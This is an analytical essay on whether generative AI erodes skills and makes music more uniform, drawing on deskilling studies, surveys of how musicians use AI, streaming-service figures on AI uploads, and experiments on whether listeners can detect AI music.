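Skill loss is easiest to study in experts. Doctors performing a colonoscopy look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark suspicious spots on their screens. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the clinics introduced AI, they used it on some days and not on others. Before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations performed without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

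Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less attentive when working without AI, but other changes may have contributed. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the free places from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been busier and the patients different. Detection rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as would happen if those earlier rates had been high by chance. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of examinations, lower than their earlier rate without it. That gap was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it may be a sign that something besides unaided skill had changed.

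The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling from medical AI. A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors before, during and after they used AI. It recorded how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 examinations.

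| Doctors | Before AI (%) | With AI (%) | After AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| Inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, they performed no better or worse after using it than before. Some loss of skill could have been hidden, because several of them performed very few examinations in the last phase and they had gained up to two years of ordinary experience by then.

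The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary. But the uncertainty in the Norwegian result is wide enough to include a fall among experienced doctors from 28 to about 23 per cent. It is unclear from the two studies whether using AI for a few months makes an expert worse, and neither supports the idea of permanent loss.

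### People learning something new

The evidence is stronger that AI can get in the way of learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. Anthropic, the AI company that employs Tamkin, gives the average scores as 50 and 67 per cent, a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15.

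The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which probably taught them what to look for. Scores also varied widely among the AI users. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent. Two who generated code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86 per cent. These groups are tiny, and the more curious programmers may have been better learners anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people would remember a month later.

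Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran larger trials with 1,222 people in total. In the better of their two trials on fractions, participants worked through 11 problems with or without GPT-5, then did three more alone. Those who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the last three, compared with 77 per cent for those who had not. They also skipped slightly more problems, though possibly by chance. An earlier trial found a bigger gap, partly because its rules for excluding weak participants worked less well when people had AI to answer for them.

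People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who had asked for hints and 77 per cent for those who never had the AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who had it and ignored it solved 89 per cent. Ignoring the AI can't have improved their fractions, so they were probably more determined from the start, although their scores on an easy pretest were similar. The same could be true of those who asked for hints. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning hints at random, and found that the hints did harm.

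A better-designed tutor may still help, though a tool described as a coach does not necessarily teach. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students AI for mathematics practice. Unrestricted help improved the students' practice scores, but they did worse than other students once it was removed. A version that guided students step by step avoided most of this harm.

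How easily people can get help also matters, as it does with presets. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. When help cost less, they asked for it more often, and those who asked did worse in the final round. Tools that save more effort may therefore also replace more practice.

People may not notice what they have failed to learn. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants who had AI help with a game scored in discs had no reliable advantage when they then played alone, yet they rated their unaided success more highly than people who had never had help rated theirs. Those who had often explained their reasoning to the AI did play better afterwards, by an average of 1.78 discs a game. A musician might similarly mistake the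 quality of her AI-assisted recordings for her own ability.

The longest record in this group comes from competitive programming. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the practice website Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite contests that forbid AI. The contests may have selected people who used AI to support their practice, or the prospect of an unaided test may have given people a reason to keep practising. Auditions and live concerts could have the same effect on musicians.

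### How far this applies to artists

The programming experiment is the closest to music production. Beginners learning Trio, like beginners learning to program a synthesizer, try something, get a bad result and have to find out why. A producer who asks a tool for a finished sound misses that experience. Colonoscopy is more like the work of a recording engineer who listens for wrong notes and clumsy edits. An engineer who relies on software to find them might listen less carefully when it is unavailable.

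None of the AI experiments tested a physical performance such as drumming, singing or drawing. A chatbot can solve a fraction problem for someone learning fractions, but a music generator can't practise the drums for someone learning to play them. It can only lead her to give up lessons because a recording is easier to get, and whether she does depends on why she wanted to play. Many musicians practise because they enjoy it, while participants paid a flat fee to solve fractions have little reason to struggle.

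The time scales are also very different. Ten minutes of help may leave people briefly distracted or annoyed, and the effect could vanish by the next day or accumulate over years. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that data from everyday AI use mostly show people applying skills they already have, while experiments on learning are small. The large studies of digital artists share the first limitation, because they followed people who were already making art before image generators arrived.

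Some artistic skills can be tested, even though there is no agreed way to score art. Researchers could ask producers to recreate a given sound on a synthesizer without presets, or ask illustrators to draw a posed figure. A music college could randomly give half its first-year students a generator for their coursework, then test all of them without it after a year. This would provide better evidence about musicians than studies of colonoscopies do.

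### Is a lost skill worth keeping?

Many skills can be lost without much harm. Tape editors once joined recordings with razor blades and sticky tape, and few engineers want to return to that. The time saved could be spent listening. If a tool reliably does a job that nobody enjoys, people become less able to do it by hand only because they have stopped wasting time on it.

New skills also replace old ones. According to Flypaper, drummers, who felt they had to adapt to changing times, programmed the early drum-machine beats themselves. In *The whole process left me feeling flat and empty*, Jones, a veteran editor of music-technology magazines, says that digital audio workstations opened music to many people without traditional technique, but doubts that typing a request to a generator is creative in the same way and thinks it removes the enjoyable part. A father writing on FlowingData likewise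 values the struggle in his children's piano lessons because it makes getting a song right more satisfying. These are reasons to learn an instrument even if a machine could make a better recording, but they concern the pleasure of playing and not the variety of music.

Tools can also teach. As young men, Duke Ellington and Fats Waller both studied James P. Johnson's piano rolls by following the keys with their fingers as the player piano pressed them down. The player piano, one of the machines Sousa expected to destroy amateur playing, showed pupils exactly which notes to play. They could slow it down, but they still had to learn the movements themselves. A finished audio file from a generator shows much less, unless the user can separate the parts and see the notes.

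### Skill as a way out

Even a skill that musicians rarely need could matter if it lets them leave a narrow style, and the skill they need depends on the style. Brian Eno moved beyond the DX7's presets by learning to program it. A band that wants a flexible tempo must be able to stay together without a click track. Someone who starts from an AI draft needs to be able to edit it, since editing restored much of the variety in the story-writing experiments. A general decline in musical ability would therefore matter less than losing one of these specific skills.

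Only a few people need the skill to start a new style, because others can copy what they discover. But the fewer people have it, the longer a new style is likely to take to appear. Suppose 100,000 musicians can work outside the prevailing style. Each year one in a thousand of them seriously tries, and one attempt in a hundred produces something that others want to copy. A new style then appears about once a year. If only 5,000 musicians have the skill, a new style appears about once every twenty years.

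Cheap tools may make up for the loss they cause, because they also attract newcomers. If a tool attracts a million newcomers and one in ten thousand of them stumbles on something strange each year, that adds a hundred accidents a year. If these are as promising as trained musicians' experiments, new styles will appear as often as before. Phuture's acid sound was one such accident, although it also relied on DJ Pierre's sense of what dancers liked, a skill he had learned elsewhere.

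Adorno's expert arrangers produced uniform songs, which suggests that skill alone is not enough to move musicians away from a common style. They also need a reason to leave it, and they have little incentive to maintain the skills they would need to do so. A producer who spends an hour a day on a skill she may never use gives up that time herself, while everyone who later copies her new style shares the benefit. Too few people may therefore maintain such skills, even if each of them decides sensibly. This is an argument for funding music lessons and for holding competitions in which people perform without the tool.

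Musicians can sometimes recover a skill that has died out. The harpsichord went out of general use around 1800. Players revived it from the 1880s using old books and surviving instruments, but the makers they relied on had been trained to build pianos, and for decades many new harpsichords had heavy, piano-like frames that changed the sound. Workshops such as Frank Hubbard and William Dowd's in Boston began building them in the old way again only around 1950, more than sixty years after the revival began, even though there were old instruments to copy throughout.

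## How far the history of music tools applies to generative AI

Song generators such as Suno, which turn a written request into a finished recording, have something in common with two kinds of earlier tool that had opposite effects on music. One of the DX7's preset sounds, an electric piano, appeared on a large share of the hits of 1986, while the TR-808 and the TB-303 helped musicians start new styles.

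| | Preset | Drum machine | Workstation | Song generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What users can leave to it | One timbre | Drum sounds, timing, sometimes the pattern | Grid, loops, templates | Tune, words, arrangement, performance, timbre and mix |
| Room for misuse | Little on the DX7 | A lot if knobs change the sound at once | A lot, with skill | Some, through errors and editing |
| Makers who share it | About 150,000 (DX7, 1983–86) | About 12,000 (TR-808) | Many, across several programs | Many, perhaps mostly on one service |
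| Learns from its own output | No | No | No | It can |
| Cost of a rare style | High unless it is on the list | Low for some electronic styles | Many hours | A sentence, if the model can do it |

### Many decisions at once

A preset fixes one feature of a recording, but a song generator can determine all of them, so even weak tendencies in each feature add up to make songs more alike. Suppose a song has five features (melody, harmony, arrangement, timbre and mix), each with ten options that musicians choose equally often. Two songs will match in 0.5 features on average. If everyone uses the same preset, all songs share a timbre and the average rises to 1.4. Now suppose a generator produces one common option 60 per cent of the time for each feature, and the other nine equally often the rest of the time. Two generated songs will match in about 1.9 features on average, even though no option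 appears in every song. If musicians take only the timbre from the generator and choose the rest themselves, the average is about 0.8.

Generators also give users less chance of a lucky accident like Phuture's. Someone who types a request has to describe what she wants before she hears anything, so she is less likely to come across a sound that nobody has named. Some musicians get around this by exploiting a model's errors or by editing the separate parts of a generated track.

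A useful error may not last, though. Suno's users can't keep an old model the way Brian Eno could keep his faulty DX7, because the models run on the company's computers. The website AI Musicpreneur reports that Suno has settled with the record company Warner Music Group and is retiring models that it trained on unlicensed music. A musician who has built a style around an old model's faults could suddenly lose the means to produce it.

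Suno may also dominate its market more than any synthesizer did. According to AI Musicpreneur, it accounted for 90.4 per cent of the tracks in a report on an AI music chart, based on 1,551 submissions from 828 artists in early 2026. These artists chose to enter, so they may not be typical. If most AI musicians do use one service, a change to its defaults will affect most of them at once.

### The price of an unusual style

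The best reason to expect generators to make music more varied is that they reduce the cost of producing unusual styles. A songwriter who wants a sea shanty with a brass band and a trap beat no longer has to find and pay the musicians. But the producers who tested text-to-music programs found that the programs had trouble with less common kinds of music, so she may need many attempts.

Suppose an ordinary ballad used to take 20 hours to produce and the shanty 200. With a generator, the ballad takes two attempts of three minutes each and the shanty takes sixty. The extra time for the shanty has fallen from 180 hours to less than three, so a songwriter who wants one is far better off. But the shanty used to take ten times as long as the ballad and now takes thirty times as long. Someone who only wants tracks to upload can produce thirty ballads in the time it takes to get one good shanty. The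 generator could therefore encourage committed musicians to experiment while filling streaming services with ordinary songs.

In *Over-production*, Sam Inglis, the editor of the recording magazine Sound On Sound, worries about ordinary songs. He argues that social media algorithms reward quantity because they can't measure quality, and that humans can't compete with AI at repeating what musicians have already done. He doesn't object to AI that assists musicians, but wants them to use it to take music somewhere new.

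### How musicians use AI

If the number of decisions matters this much, it is more useful to know what musicians leave to AI than how many use it. Most surveys report only the number of users, and their results vary widely. ArtistDirect's *AI Music Adoption Among Musicians* (2026) compares several of them.

| Survey | Who answered | Respondents | Had used AI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LANDR | Users of a music-software company | 1,241 | 87 |
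| Moises | Musicians, about 80% of them recruited through a music app | 1,525 | 67 |
| Teosto | Members of a Finnish rights society | 1,108 | 47 |
| APRA AMCOS | Members of an Australian and New Zealand rights society | 4,274 | 38 |
| SGAE | Members of a Spanish rights society | 1,257 | 34 |

Rights societies collect royalties for songwriters and composers, so their members include many people with no particular interest in software. LANDR and Moises offer AI tools, and their customers are more likely than other musicians to use such tools. If 40 per cent of all musicians used AI, and those who did were ten times as likely as the others to answer a software company's survey, 87 per cent of the respondents would be AI users. A factor of ten is large, so other differences between the surveys probably contributed. For example, the APRA AMCOS figure is for 2024, while LANDR's survey took place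 in late 2025.

People also disagree about what counts as using AI. Moises is best known for using AI to separate a recording into voice, drums and other parts. About 80 per cent of respondents to its survey came through the app, yet only 67 per cent of the whole sample reported using AI in the past year. Some may have stopped using the app, but others probably did not count separating a recording as using AI.

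Technical and creative uses of AI have different effects on variety. A producer who uses AI to remove noise, detect chords or isolate a voice leaves no decision about melody or style to it, and the isolated voice may give her new material to sample. A songwriter who records a demo and asks AI for several arrangements hands over more decisions, although ArtistDirect describes some songwriters who go through hundreds of requests and then add their own parts. "Track factories" hand over the most, generating songs in bulk and uploading them with little human review.

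Many creators draw a line between assistance and full generation. The creative platform Uppbeat surveyed 1,792 musicians, video makers and others in early 2026. *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI* (Houghton, 2026) reports that almost 60 per cent of them were happy to use AI assistance, but only 6.7 per cent found fully AI-generated content acceptable. People aged 16 to 24 were the least likely to use AI tools, which we would not expect if newcomers were the first to give up traditional skills. Even among entrants to the AI music chart, only 19 per cent described their tracks as fully AI-generated, though they may have wanted to emphasise their own part.

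These surveys, however, count people rather than tracks. If 95 musicians release ten tracks each in a year and five producers of fully generated songs release a thousand each, those five make up 5 per cent of the producers but supply 84 per cent of the tracks. Most musicians could therefore use AI sparingly while fully generated songs make up a large share of new releases.

### How much new music is AI-made

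Deezer, a French streaming service, has published figures on AI-generated uploads for longer than its rivals. The Next Web's *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI* (2026) puts fully AI-generated tracks at roughly 10 per cent of daily uploads in January 2025 and 18 per cent that April. Deezer published later figures in *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025), a November filing (Deezer, 2025) and *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

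| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads (%) | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28 | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34 | 97,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | 50 on peak days | 90,000 |

The Next Web took the last figure to mean that AI made more than half of the month's uploads, but Deezer specified "on peak days" in its notes, so the monthly share may have been lower. The daily number was still nearly 90,000 in October 2026, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). The last column of the table is approximate because Deezer rounds its figures, but it shows no sign that people are uploading less of their own music as AI tracks multiply.

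Reports in August 2026 gave lower shares, from about a third to almost 40 per cent. The figure of a third dates from April, when Apple Music's vice president Oliver Schusser told Billboard that more than a third of the tracks delivered to the service were "100% AI", as AppleInsider reported at the time. *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks* (Alston, 2026) repeated the figure.

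The higher figure comes from SubmitHub, a website that musicians use to send songs to playlists and blogs. Simpson reports in *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* that SubmitHub ran its own detector on more than a million pieces of music released in July. The detector classed 23.2 per cent as fully AI-generated and another 15.3 per cent as containing AI audio that people had modified. Together they make 38.5 per cent, but only the 23.2 per cent is comparable with Deezer's and Apple's figures.

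SubmitHub also asked artists about tracks its detector had flagged this year, and 31 per cent denied using AI. If all these denials were true, and the same proportion of July's flagged tracks were false alarms, the total would fall from 38.5 to about 27 per cent. But some of these artists probably did use AI and were embarrassed to admit it.

Detectors can also miss AI music. In *What AI-Music Detectors Actually Detect*, a detector trained on several versions of Suno recognised versions 3.5 and 5.5 but tended to classify songs as real if they came from version 4, which was missing from its training data. It had learned the traces left by particular versions, not something common to all of them. Deezer says its detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Deezer also sells the detector, so it has a commercial reason to stress both its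 accuracy and the size of the problem.

### How much of it people hear

AI songs make up a far smaller share of listening. Schusser put it below 0.5 per cent on Apple Music, and the company described it as "significantly less than 1%" in an open letter in May, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to 'keep music fair'*. Deezer puts it at 1 to 3 per cent of streams, but says that up to 85 per cent of AI song streams in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that somebody faked plays to collect royalties. If that proportion still holds, genuine listening to AI songs is about 0.15 to 0.45 per cent of streams, close to Apple's figure.

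Fraud also makes uploads a poor guide to taste. Someone who pays for fake plays doesn't need to please listeners, so the style of her songs hardly matters to her, and she has no reason to ask an AI generator for anything unusual.

The gap between uploads and listening does not prove that people reject AI music. Plays are spread over decades of recordings, so new releases of any kind receive a much smaller share of listening than of uploads. A fairer test would compare AI songs with songs released in the same month by equally unknown human artists. Streaming services also limit how many people come across AI music. Deezer leaves the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and says this is why they get few streams.

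Spotify announced in August 2026 that by default it would not recommend "AI Personas", artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated, regardless of how they make their music. A real person who releases fully generated songs under her own name can still be eligible for recommendation, while someone who records real instruments but releases the music under an AI-generated persona may not be.

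In July Deezer also announced that it would delete AI tracks that nobody had played for six months. This should remove a lot of spam, but it could also remove strange experiments that have not yet found an audience. Charanjit Singh's album of ragas was reissued 28 years after its release. Deezer would have deleted an AI-made equivalent long before then, unless somebody played it occasionally.

Many listeners have nonetheless saved AI songs. Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that nearly 57 per cent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October had at least one in their playlists. In a separate Ipsos survey in eight countries, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. A few of the songs Deezer identified as AI were probably made by humans. If one in 10,000 tracks were wrongly identified, someone who had saved 1,000 human-made songs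 would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one error. Most of the 57 per cent must really have saved an AI song, but one AI song among hundreds is very little exposure.

### Whether listeners can tell

Deezer often cites a 2025 Ipsos test in which 97 per cent of people could not tell two AI songs from one human song. If people had to label each song, about one in eight (12 per cent) should have got all three right by guessing. Only 3 per cent did, which suggests that these particular songs misled people, perhaps because the human one sounded artificial, or that many people did not commit to an answer.

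Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more informative test. They paired songs that Suno users had posted online between 2023 and early 2025 with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates such generators. Some pairs were random and others sounded very similar. All 308 participants whose answers counted had passed an attention check by recognising the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony.

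When participants named one song in a random pair as AI-made, they were right 53 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the two songs were similar, they were right 66 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent if the songs also had lyrics. These figures exclude the 43 per cent of answers in which participants said both songs were AI-made, neither was, or they could not decide. Participants who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better.

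Similar pairs may be easier to tell apart because the songs differ in fewer other ways. Participants often mentioned the voices and lyrics, and "generic" was one of the most common labels the researchers gave to their comments, though it could refer to either song. People listening to a playlist have no matching human song for comparison, so they will probably notice less than the participants did. Songs from newer generators are also likely to be harder to detect. In blind comparisons in *Melody or Machine* (2025), listeners already rated songs from some generators as more realistic than human-made ones.

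### Whether a label changes what they like

Experiments on how people respond to music labelled as AI-made have produced mixed results. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (Stammer, Strauss and Knees, 2025) reviews several that found no consistent prejudice against AI music. In others, people rated identical piano performances higher when they believed a human was playing, and liked AI pieces less after learning that AI had made them. The effect seems to depend on the style of music. In experiments by Shank and colleagues, telling people that a piece was by AI lowered their liking of classical music but not of electronic music.

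Stammer and colleagues also ran an experiment with 178 people. All the music was generated by Suno or Stable Audio and covered fifteen subgenres, from bossa nova to doom metal. Some participants were told that AI had made it, some believed it came from film soundtracks, and some had to guess the source of each excerpt. Participants' general attitude to AI was the best predictor of how much they liked the music. But they answered the questions about AI after the listening test, so disappointing music may have worsened their attitude.

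If labels harm electronic music less than other genres, they could encourage people who use generators to concentrate on it. Apple Music may provide a test later in 2026, when it will start showing a "Made With AI" label on tracks where AI created "a material portion". The label could apply even to songs that a musician mostly wrote and played herself. The dance-music store Beatport has banned AI-generated tracks, as Mixmag Asia's *AI detected in 40% of music released in July, study reveals* (2026) mentions. AI music has therefore lost a specialist outlet in the genre where listeners seem to mind it least.

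### Has the loop begun?

For the loop to begin, people would have to hear enough AI music to develop a taste for it, and toolmakers would have to respond to that taste. The Ipsos surveys show that exposure has grown but enthusiasm has not. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of people who said they had never listened to fully AI-generated music fell by 7 percentage points, to 32 per cent. But the share of streaming users willing to try it out of curiosity fell by 5 points, to 61 per cent. In the United States, the share who thought AI a valuable tool for musicians fell by 17 points, to 37 per cent.

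The entertainment-data company Luminate found a similar trend during 2025. Its measure of net interest in AI music fell from −13 per cent in May to −20 per cent in November, according to Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026). The measure is negative when more people feel uncomfortable than comfortable. About a third of people were indifferent.

All these surveys measure attitudes to AI rather than to sounds. Someone who dislikes the idea of AI music can still get used to its typical voices and drums if she doesn't know the music is AI-generated, much as listeners may have got used to pitch correction they didn't notice. In *The Creation Of AI-Generated Music Isn't The Biggest Problem*, Jenke (2026) complains that the public did not seem to care that a track widely heard on Australian radio in July was allegedly AI-generated. If the allegation is true, radio can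 make an AI song popular even while streaming services restrict such music. But one hit doesn't show that listeners now want more AI songs.

A change of taste should also affect the music that people still make themselves. Listeners' expectations might be changing if human-made songs were moving towards the harmony and timbre typical of generators, and doing so fastest in the genres with the most AI music. Musicians copying AI songs directly could produce the same pattern. AI Musicpreneur reports that R&B and soul made up 31.7 per cent of the entries to the AI music chart, so these genres would be a good place to look for it. Their large share is not itself evidence of homogenisation, because many human musicians also work in them.

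A generator could reinforce its own style, even without any change in taste, if its developer trained new models on its past output. In July 2026 ArtistDirect reported that a security breach had exposed Suno's use of training material taken from YouTube, Deezer and the lyrics website Genius. If a developer collected Deezer's new uploads today without filtering them, more than half the tracks would be AI-generated on some days. Developers can use detectors to leave most of these out.

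Licensing should also reduce this risk, because record companies' older catalogues predate song generators. But a company can license only the music it controls. If developers come to rely on a few large catalogues, styles that survive mainly on small labels or in private recordings may be missing from the training data, which would make them harder to generate convincingly.
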